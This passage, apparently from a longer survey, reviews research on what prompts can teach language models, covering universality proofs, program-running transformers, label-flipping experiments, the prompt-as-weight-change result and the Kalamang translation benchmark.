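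An earlier proof, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, stores the functions in the weights instead. It rounds inputs and outputs to a grid and constructs a transformer that holds a list of every function from grid to grid, so the prompt only has to identify an entry. If the input and the output are each a single number with four possible values, the list has 4⁴ = 256 functions, and greater precision requires a longer list and a deeper network. Both proofs show that some transformer can approximate any function in a large class when it gets the right prompt, but the prompt supplies the function only in the later one. Universality alone therefore doesn't show whether the information about the function comes from the prompt or the weights.

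### A transformer that runs programs

A lookup table needs an entry near every possible input, so it can't cover inputs of unlimited length. A program can. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct one transformer that computes any computable function when the prompt contains a program for it. The program is for a simple machine with two tapes. Each tape is an endless row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a head positioned over one cell. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line depending on what the cell contains, or halt. This program, for example, flips the cell under one head:

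1. If the cell contains 1, go to line 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough to write every program, because the distance of a jump is written as a row of plus or minus signs (here three pluses).

The transformer runs the program by writing out each step. If the cell contains 1, the output records a jump of three lines, then the writing of a 0, then a halt. The tapes exist only as the moves and writes in this record, and at each step the fixed weights use it to compute which instruction comes next and what the heads are reading. Without the written steps, a transformer of this type can't even determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The method is also fairly efficient. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t steps.

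Qiu and colleagues point out that the network can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many weights. The prompt can't list all the answers either, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. The weights contain an interpreter that runs the procedure given in the prompt, so almost none of these functions is latent in the network in the narrow sense.

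The main theorem assumes exact arithmetic and "hard" attention, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the attention. Real transformers use softmax, which always gives every position some attention. Petrov (2025) warns in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that this difference matters because softmax attention inevitably spreads out as the text gets longer. The model could then become unreliable at finding one relevant write in a very long record.

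### Whether the weights have to be special

These proofs are weak evidence about language models because the researchers chose the weights. They show that prompts can control some possible network this freely, but not that they can do so with existing models. Petrov and colleagues describe their network as "constructed rather than trained", and Petrov leaves open whether training ever produces a model that prompts can control so freely. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens such a proof needs by changing a component of the network's first layer, but this change makes the network less like existing models.

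Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove this assumption for soft prompts. They give a one-layer transformer random weights and never train it. For almost every draw of the weights, they can construct a soft prompt that makes the network approximate any given function from a broad class of continuous functions. The construction again uses a weighted average of stored values, and they find the prompt by solving linear equations that give each value the right amount of attention. Random weights contain no information about the function, so all of that information must come from the prompt. The result is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' finding that tuning a soft prompt can get an untrained transformer to predict coin flips.

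However, the equations may require any vectors, and the size of these vectors grows with the length of the prompt. Someone typing words can use only the fixed vectors of the vocabulary. The query in this proof is also a single point rather than a passage of text. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary text can program an ordinary trained model.

### A universal machine in an existing language model

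In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) looked for a single system prompt that would make Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights. A system prompt is a fixed text placed before every input, and a universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine.

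They started from a known universal machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols, and translated it into rules for rewriting a string. Each step finds the rule for the string's first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols that the rule specifies to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Many rules only move the first symbol to the end. For example, if the string is a, b, c and the rule for "a, b" specifies "a", the new string is b, c, a. The string therefore works as a loop whose contents eventually return to the front. Each symbol records what the tape contains at one place, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps move the head. The translation needs 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.

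Schuurmans and colleagues represented each symbol by a pair of tokens and included the full set of rules in the system prompt more than once. They turned off random sampling so that the same input always gave the same output. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. This is stronger evidence than a high score on a sample of problems, because the model's input is always the system prompt and the input for one rule, so checking every rule covers computations of any length.

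The rest of the system is a simple loop outside the model, which provides unlimited memory and determines what the model reads at each step. In ordinary decoding, each new token goes directly after the text the model has just read. Here the loop keeps a string that can grow far longer than the context. It gives the model two symbols from the string, adds the model's output to the far end, and moves along by one symbol. The loop also lets the model output two symbols, which only 16 of the rules require. Without those rules the string could never grow, and the system could not simulate every Turing machine.

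Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided" because the loop only moves symbols around. But they also prove that the same loop can make a 4-gram model universal, and a 4-gram model is just a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it. The language model therefore only has to look up the right entry in a list each time for the system to be universal. The process is also extremely slow. Moving the simulated head one place to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 steps, each with its own call to the model.

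Gemini must have learned in training how to find a line in a list and copy what follows, since the prompt would have been useless otherwise. The rules were almost certainly new to it, because Schuurmans and colleagues derived them for this purpose and chose the token pairs themselves. It seems reasonable to say that faithful rule-following was latent in the weights and the program was new. A defender of the selection view could reply that the model only looked things up, which it could already do. A processor likewise only carries out its built-in instructions, yet people say a new program lets a computer do something new. The ability to simulate a universal machine belongs to the model, the prompt and the loop together.

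What a prompt can supply depends on how well training has taught the model to follow instructions, because a program is of little use to a model that can't follow it reliably. If the model made one mistake in every 10,000 lookups, it would make about 98 mistakes in moving the head one place on that string of 100 symbols.

### How much a text prompt can carry

Even a model that follows every rule perfectly can use only the rules that fit in its prompt. Petrov's counting argument can be illustrated with a vocabulary of four tokens, where the query and the answer are one token each. Each of the four queries can have any of four answers, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible maps from queries to answers. There are only four one-token prompts, and each produces one map, so at least 252 maps have no one-token prompt that produces them. The 256 four-token prompts would be just enough to cover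 every map if the weights gave each prompt a different one. The argument assumes only that the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

A soft prompt can avoid this limit because there are far more possible vectors than tokens. Petrov proves that one tuned vector can make a specially constructed transformer produce any of the 256 maps, and likewise for larger vocabularies. He also reports a test on LLaMA-7B, whose 32,000-token vocabulary limits one-token prompts to at most 32,000 different continuations. Varying a single vector produced 46,812 different ten-token continuations in a non-exhaustive search.

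Counting also gives the most information a text prompt can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A prompt of 2,000 tokens can carry about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, and a prompt of a million tokens about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. Meaningful text carries much less, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, even at one bit each, could hold over 10,000 times as much information as the million-token prompt.

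How much this matters depends on what the prompt has to supply. A procedure can be very short. For example, the 15-state universal machine has a table of 30 entries, each giving a symbol, a direction and a next state, and the whole table fits in about 180 bits. Unrelated facts take more room. If the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions follow no pattern, recording them takes 10,000 bits, so a prompt would need at least about 600 tokens to convey them, however capable the model is.

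A network may also be unable to use information that fits in its prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* describes simple sets of examples that no prompt of any length, hard or soft, can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce. The examples share a token, and the prompt pulls that token's output toward a point that depends only on the token and the prompt. That point is the same in every example, even if the right answers lie in different directions. The proof assumes that the layer's weight matrices lose no information and that its MLP meets a further condition. For deeper transformers, the paper gives conditions under which no prompt can make the model reproduce a function that gives two inputs the same output. A model that doesn't meet these conditions may not have the limitation.

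### Finding a prompt that works

A prompt that supplies an ability may exist but be difficult to find. Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite list of queries and answers, and consider whether a given transformer has a hard prompt, of at most polynomial length, that makes the answers probable enough. They prove that deciding this is NP-complete and that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be satisfied by setting variables to true or false. They convert any 3-SAT problem into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the conditions can be satisfied. The result holds even for a task with one query and one answer.

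Yu and colleagues construct these transformers for the proof, so the theorem concerns the worst case. If, as most experts believe, NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, no fast method can find the best prompt for every transformer and task. Fast methods may still work for the models people use, and people often find useful prompts for those models in minutes.

The length of the prompt matters as well. Yu and colleagues prove that a short prompt barely affects the average probability of a long answer's tokens, while Qiu and colleagues prove that a short program can control a computation of any length. These results are compatible because the proofs assume different kinds of attention. Yu and colleagues use softmax attention, in which the prompt's share of the attention shrinks as the answer grows. Qiu and colleagues use hard attention, which can pick out a single instruction at any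 distance. Yu and colleagues' theorem applies when the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example as its square root (a 100-token prompt for a 10,000-token answer). For any given transformer, the prompt's average effect per token then falls below any chosen level once the answers are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length for a real model.

A very long prompt has the opposite problem, because it swamps the query, which then hardly affects the answer. If N queries of equal length that end in the same token have N different answers, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) can't fall much below ln N, the loss from guessing at random among the N answers. This theorem assumes that the answers are longer than the queries, so it doesn't strictly cover the Gemini experiment, where they were not. But that experiment suggests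 that a prompt can be much longer than a query without swamping it. The model gave the right output for every pair, even though each copy of the rules takes up more than 12,000 tokens and each query only four.

A prompt found by searching for good results on a set of examples may also just store the answers to them. Yu and colleagues prove that success on the examples is guaranteed to carry over to new cases only if there are enough examples relative to the prompt's length. For prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 945,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new cases is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the examples. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every prompt the search might find. Someone who writes a single prompt from an understanding of the task, before seeing the test examples,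 can check it to the same standard with about 200 examples.

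## The case that selecting a skill and learning one differ by degree

When Gemini simulated a universal machine, it applied a skill learned in training, looking up rules, to rules given in the prompt. On the view that selecting a skill and learning one differ by degree, most successful prompts work this way. The weights hold general procedures for learning from text, the context supplies the data, and how much each contributes varies by task. A request for a French translation relies almost entirely on the weights, while a request to sort digits in an invented order relies more on the context.

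The Bayesian argument for selection also fits this view, because training sets the starting odds of each task and the examples in the prompt then shift them. If the odds against a task start at 1,000 to 1 and each example halves them, the task becomes more likely than not after ten examples. If they start at 10 to 1, it takes four. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and includes no point at which selecting a skill becomes learning one.

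Researchers can measure how much the context adds by comparing a system's performance with and without its accumulated experience. The difference is called the gain. But the gain doesn't show whether the model selected a skill it learned in training or learned a new one from the context. To tell, researchers need cases in which the weights and the context favour different answers. The simplest way to create one is to change the labels on the examples in a prompt.

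### Experiments with changed labels

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review to classify. If the labels are correct, a model that recognises the task and a model that learns it from the examples will give the same answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by replacing the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the models still generally did better than with no examples.

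Other changes lowered scores more. In three of four set-ups, replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and answer to expect. Min and colleagues wrote that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They added that the models do learn in a broader sense, which includes adapting to the format and the range of answers.

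Pan and colleagues used random labels to isolate task recognition. To isolate task learning, they removed the instructions and used abstract labels (numbers, letters or symbols), assigned afresh in each prompt, so that only the examples could show what a label meant. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or examples increased, and even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights beat chance by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models did badly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

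Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so the more closely a model followed the examples, the lower it scored.

| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that only learns from the examples | Result |
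|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No change | Falls to chance | Down 0 to 5 points (Min and colleagues) |
| Abstract | Falls to chance | No change | Two of the largest models matched their scores with ordinary labels, given 16 examples (Pan and colleagues) |
| Flipped | Stays at 90.3% | Falls to 9.7% | Fell from 90.3% to 22.5% in text-davinci-002 (Wei and colleagues) |

The last row is for an OpenAI model that came after GPT-3. If it had always followed the flipped labels while making errors at its usual rate, it would have scored 9.7%. Its actual score was about 84% of the way from the score it would have gotten by ignoring the examples to that 9.7%. Smaller models' scores hardly changed, and those in the GPT-3 family fell no further than chance.

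Further training also shifted the balance. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM was also better than PaLM at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points in the smallest version. The extra training had improved the models' ability to learn from examples, but it had also strengthened their tendency to read "positive" as positive, and this second effect was larger when the two conflicted.

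Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, explained why the first experiment had found so little effect. It measured only whether the top answer was right, used a fixed and fairly small number of examples, and included just one model with more than 20 billion weights. On some tasks the models were also close to guessing, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Kossen and colleagues measured the probability a model gave the right label, for every number of examples that fit in the context. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On film reviews, the probability of the right label was typically about 1.7 times as high with correct labels in the prompt as with random ones.

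The researchers also built a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to identify the sender of private messages that two of them had written. LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than chance, and improved with more examples. Training may have given the models a general idea of what it means to identify an author, but the difference between these two people's styles could only have come from the prompt.

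Learning from examples had limits, though. When the labels contradicted a model's habits from training, performance levelled off before the model had fully adopted the new labels, and none of the instructions Kossen and colleagues added fixed this. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones. If a model simply updated its odds with each example, enough examples would overcome any starting point, and their order wouldn't matter. The experiments therefore support the idea that weights and context both contribute, but not that a model combines them as an ideal reasoner would.

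### Learning tasks from many examples

Film reviews are a poor test of learning because models already know so much about them. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) instead tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%.

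De Wynter starts from a standard definition in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner has learned a task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most ε, where δ and ε are small numbers chosen in advance. De Wynter requires this to hold even if the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. For instance, a model that has seen only small mazes should handle large ones.

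In seven of the nine tasks, the best average score across models came with 50 or 100 examples, far more than the few that people often put in a prompt. Instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but nearly reached the level seen with real instructions. We would expect this if models gradually relied more on the examples and less on whatever the instructions bring out.

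The results varied widely between tasks. The models found a given pattern in a string 94% of the time on average with the best prompt, but judged paths out of mazes correctly only 63% of the time, although in theory the same simple kind of machine can do both. Accuracy also fell as the test cases moved away from the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In half of the tasks, classic methods such as decision trees beat the models' average, though these methods could train on 2,000 examples while a prompt held at most 100. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

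The second half of that conclusion depends on an unusually strict standard. Under the usual definition of learning, the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so a learner can meet it and still fail on larger mazes. The classic methods also got worse on shifted cases in all but one of the tasks where de Wynter tried them, and nobody doubts that a decision tree learns from data. The results are better evidence that in-context learning is limited than that it differs in kind from other learning. They may also understate what current models can do, because the study left out models trained to reason at length, which de Wynter expected to do better. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) similarly concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of running an independent symbolic algorithm.

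### Copying an example and combining definitions

A model can give the right answer after making very shallow use of its prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which shallow and deeper use lead to different answers. Each prompt invents word endings. In one, "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt then gives three examples with made-up words:

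- small, one: gib-il-um
- small, many: vok-il-nak
- big, one: zud-or-um

The prompt ends with a request for the form of "wug" that means big and many. A model that combines the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the ending of the closest example, which means big and one, will answer "wug-or-um". Neither answer can come from memory, because the words, endings and meanings change in every prompt.

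Yang and colleagues measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)].

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia, with 12 billion weights, copied while Qwen3, with 1.7 billion, combined. The researchers then stopped the models from attending to particular words. In models that copied, hiding the ending of the closest example affected the answer more than hiding the word "many" in the question, while the reverse was true in models that combined. The two effects were much closer in the middle-group models they measured, so both the preferred answer and the part of the prompt that influenced it most varied continuously.

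The task shows that learning from a prompt is a matter of degree, though it doesn't directly separate selecting a trained skill from learning a new one, because copying and combining both use new material from the context. The copying models had learned part of the new system, including the ending for "big", but couldn't use all of it. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of the requested meaning with that of another meaning, even the copying models changed their answers to match if the prompt already showed the required combination, but they rarely did so if they had to construct it.

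### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that, in one block of a transformer and for a given query, adding a context has exactly the same effect as a simple change to the weights. This blurs the sharpest distinction between prompting and training, which is that only training changes the weights.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, which begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the vector that attention produces for the query without the context, and a′ the vector it produces with the context. With the context, the first step of the MLP gives Wa′. To get the same result without the context, one needs a matrix M such that

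(W + M)a = Wa′, or Ma = W(a′ − a).

As long as a isn't zero, this matrix works:

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖² by a gives W(a′ − a), as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels. M is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of a single row, which means it has rank one. Of all the matrices that solve the equation, M changes the weights least, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries.

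Suppose W leaves every vector as it is, a is (1, 2), and the context changes a to (2, 1). The formula gives a matrix M with the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). Multiplying M by (1, 2) gives (1, −1), and adding this to (1, 2) gives (2, 1), the same result as with the context.

Real transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these, the weight change equivalent to the context includes an added vector as well as the matrix, and it applies to each block in turn. In a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, the blocks' outputs with the context matched their outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

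This makes prompting harder to distinguish from training, because some forms of training work in much the same way. LoRA, for example, adds low-rank matrices to a model's weights. Dherin and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer on the same examples that they put in its context. The changes from fine-tuning and from the context reduced the model's error at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions.

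Prompting still differs from fine-tuning in important ways. The matrix M depends on a and a′, and therefore on the query. Suppose a second query gives (2, 1) without the context and (2, 3) with it. The matrix from the first query would turn (2, 1) into (2.8, 0.2) instead of (2, 3). Fine-tuning has to find one change that works for every query, and that change stays in the model, while the effect of a prompt disappears with the context. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single matrix that would work across queries by fitting one to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer transformer. It reproduced the effect of the context on new queries closely but not exactly.

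The theorem also doesn't show that a model learns anything from its prompt, because it holds for every context, including gibberish, and for every set of weights, including those of an untrained network. Every context has the same effect as some change to the weights, but some changes to the weights have no matching context. In the experiments by Petrov and colleagues, fine-tuning taught a one-layer network to sort in descending order, which no prefix could have done.

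### Measuring how latent an ability is

If abilities are latent by degree, researchers should be able to measure the degree, for example by counting how many parameters they must train to bring an ability out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed rose with the number of parameters along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has no sudden break.

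At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. A change that small can't contain a body of facts, so most of what the model needed must have been in the weights already. But it could contain a short procedure, such as the 23-byte table for the 15-state universal machine. A low count is therefore good evidence that a model already had the knowledge a task requires, but weaker evidence that it had the method. Disposition may also explain part of the gap, for example if the model fails to give answers in the expected form.

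Another way to place a skill between selection and learning is to count the examples it takes. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on 29 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the possible improvement in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. The same fine-tuning did little for versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and sometimes made them worse. Reasoning was apparently much easier to bring out in the larger model. Examples in a prompt can be counted the same way. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a model whose training text is a mixture of tasks can pick up one of them efficiently from examples in its context. They describe this as identifying a task more than learning it. De Wynter's artificial tasks needed 50 to 100 examples, which puts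 them closer to learning by this measure.

But the number of examples is an uneven measure, because an example can be anything from a one-word label to thousands of words of reasoning. *Bits That Count* (2026) instead measures, in bits, the generalisable information that a model takes from its training data. When a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching it a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits.

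A researcher can also ask how far the test task is from the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) solved a simple case of this exactly in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. Each task is a hidden vector w, and the prompt gives input-output pairs that follow y = w · x plus noise. The model must infer w from the pairs and predict the output for a new input. The training vectors come from a distribution with covariance matrix C_train, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and the test vectors come from one with covariance C_test.

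In the formula they derive, the error splits into two parts, and one of these measures how badly the two distributions match. A simpler quantity conveys the idea:

misalignment = trace(C_test C_train⁻¹) / d,

where d is the number of dimensions and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Suppose the training vectors vary a lot in one direction, with variance 1.8, and little in another, with variance 0.2. If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, the misalignment is (2/1.8)/2, or about 0.56. If they vary only in the second, it is (2/0.2)/2, or 5. Both kinds of task are possible under the training distribution, but the second is nine times as misaligned.

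The full measure also predicted errors in more realistic transformers trained on the same kind of problem. Training on a wider variety of tasks helped when the test tasks were well aligned with the training ones, but could make results worse when they weren't. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which including extreme tasks more often in training helps a model cope when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, but can make it generalise worse when data are scarce.

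*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) relates performance to both the length of the context and the KL divergence between the training and test tasks, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the paper's model, a well-constructed context moves the output toward the test task by a calculable amount.

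In these models, a task lies at some distance from what training covered, rather than being simply familiar or new. This is the best theoretical support for the view that selecting and learning differ by degree. It is hard to apply to real language models, because nobody knows the equivalent of C_train for a large part of the internet. The measures can also disagree, since a task may be far from anything in training and still need only a few bits, as with a short program for an unfamiliar machine.

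### Whether a continuum could hide two mechanisms

Critics can object that smooth results don't rule out two separate mechanisms, because an average can change gradually even if the model switches abruptly between them. Suppose that on each query a model either fully follows the flipped labels in its prompt or ignores them, and that it follows them on 84% of queries. With the figures for text-davinci-002, it would score 0.84 × 9.7 + 0.16 × 90.3, or about 22.6%, almost exactly what Wei and colleagues measured.

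There is good evidence that selecting a skill and learning one are separate mechanisms. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, recognition hardly improved with model size while learning improved a lot, which would be odd if they were the same process. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition do worse at in-context learning. *Bits That Count* also reports that bringing out a capability and teaching one produce different patterns in its measure.

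Yang and colleagues found that a model's ability to follow the prompt also developed in separate stages. They followed OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training text, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. Fine-tuning could also improve one use of the prompt without the other. Exercises in applying definitions raised a small model's accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels by 17.6 points, but did not change its performance on the word endings.

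Two separate mechanisms would be compatible with a continuum, because the weights and the context could still both contribute to performance in varying proportions. An electric bicycle has separate pedals and a motor, but it still makes sense to ask how much of its speed comes from each. The separate timetables that Yang and colleagues found also suggest that learning from a prompt consists of several skills, which fits badly with a division into two mechanisms. Pan and colleagues themselves allow that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model matches patterns in the prompt to concepts it learned in training.

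The reply works, but it makes the view more modest. If the mechanisms are separate, the proportions describe a model's results and not how it produces them, and they may change suddenly when a different mechanism takes over. To test for this, a researcher could add flipped examples one at a time and track the probability of the flipped label for each query separately. Sudden jumps at different points for different queries would suggest a switch between mechanisms, while gradual rises would suggest that both contribute at once. The curves that Kossen and colleagues published can't settle this, because each is an average over 500 sets of examples.

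## Whether a model can learn knowledge absent from its training by reading

The three views predict different results when a model reads about something its training never covered. On the selection view, a text can only bring out what the model already knows, so reading should help very little. On the supply view, the model should be able to use whatever the text contains. On the view that selecting and learning differ by degree, reading should help more when the text states the new material plainly and when training gave the model more practice in applying similar material.

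Petrov and colleagues thought that examples in a prompt could help a lot with tasks that rest on general algorithms, which a model can learn in training and reuse. But they wrote that in-context learning "will likely fail" at translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many translation pairs in the prompt. This is a reasonable prediction if prompts only select among abilities the model already has. The words of a language have arbitrary meanings, so no general procedure can work them out. A prefix had also failed to switch the researchers' own small network from German to Spanish.

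### Translating Kalamang

Testing the prediction requires a language that is absent from the training text but documented well enough to fill a prompt. Kalamang has "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025), but it has a 500-page grammar and a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues turned this material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model reads some or all of the grammar, a word list and about 400 pairs of sentences, then translates 50 short sentences into Kalamang and 50 into English. Google's Gemini team ran the test on Gemini 1.5, whose context could hold the entire book, and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

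Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, found several weaknesses in this evidence. The test sentences were few and easy, and MTOB's score ignored word order. The human translator used for comparison was not fluent in Kalamang, yet also rated the translations, including their own. Most importantly, nobody had tested the book's example sentences separately from its grammar explanations, so it was unclear which had helped.

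Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples and word pairs from the linguist's explanations, then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with different combinations of the two. A typical example gives a sentence, *bal se sor=at na ma se nan=i koyet*, labels its parts (*bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish", *at* marks the object) and translates the whole as "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." The scores below cover all 100 sentences, translated in both directions. They run from 0 to 100 and measure character and word overlap with a reference translation.

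| In the context | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same sentences, tidied up, with labels | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five relevant examples for each word in the query | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
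| The book's sentences, word list, 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list, 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The score for translating into Kalamang, the direction Petrov and colleagues had in mind, rose from 11.0 without the material to 43.7 with it, so the model must have gotten the vocabulary from the context. The prediction was wrong if "fail" means that translation pairs hardly help, but it may still be right if "fail" means falling short of good translation. A score of 43.7 is hard to interpret by itself. With nothing in its context, the same model scored 42.5 on translation into Nepali, which it had seen in training, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the tests used different sentences and languages.

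### What the model took from the grammar book

The book's examples improved translation more than its explanations did, by about 8 points into Kalamang and 7 into English, although they make up less than a fifth of the text. Adding the explanations to the best version of the examples raised the score by 0.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. In the last two rows of the table, adding the 84,000 words of explanations raised the score by 3 points into Kalamang but lowered it by half a point into English.

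Even so, the explanations alone doubled the model's score with an empty context. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the many Kalamang words that the explanations mention. They fitted a straight line that predicted the scores using only the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the context. Every combination of materials fell within the line's 95% confidence band, while the length of the context did not predict the scores. They conclude that there is no evidence that the model used grammatical explanations to translate. A fit like this could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

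Aycock and colleagues also tested a task that depends more directly on grammar, in which the model labels each part of a Kalamang sentence, as in the example about the dog. It labeled 45.4% of the parts correctly with the book's examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations alone. They then replaced the explanations with a list of the language's features, such as word order, from a linguistic database. With the examples and this list, the model reached 46.1%, slightly above the best of five systems trained for the task. The list also helped the model a little in telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. So the model could make some use of grammar when the prompt stated it briefly, though the improvements were small.

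This is a narrower achievement than learning a language from a book. The model found words and imitated patterns in the examples, which is close to using a lookup table. But it did better than simple word substitution. When translating into Kalamang, a program that replaced each word with its nearest dictionary entry scored 18.9, while Gemini scored 29.1 with the word list. Gemini got the words from its context, but most of the 10-point difference probably came from what it had learned about translation in general during training.

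Neither prompting nor changing the weights is always better, and the outcome depends on the model as well as the material. In the German-to-Spanish experiment, changing the weights worked far better than adding a prefix. But Gemini did 6 to 12 points worse when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned it on the book's sentence pairs than when it read the same pairs in its context. They suspect that Gemini's earlier training to follow instructions interfered with the fine-tuning. A small translation model fared better with fine-tuning on those pairs, scoring 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English, against 26.6 and 33.1 for Gemini reading them.

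*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) later repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then turned to Kanuri, for which the researchers could ask native speakers to translate and to judge translations. The speakers sometimes disagreed about which version of a sentence was most natural, so overlap with a single reference translation is a rough measure. Kalamang becomes less useful as a test each year, because the book is public and newer models may have trained on it. *SIEVE* (2026) also uses the benchmark but prints none of its sentences, to avoid leaking them. Anyone who runs the test now has to check first how well the model translates with nothing in its context.

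### Invented laws, games and manuals

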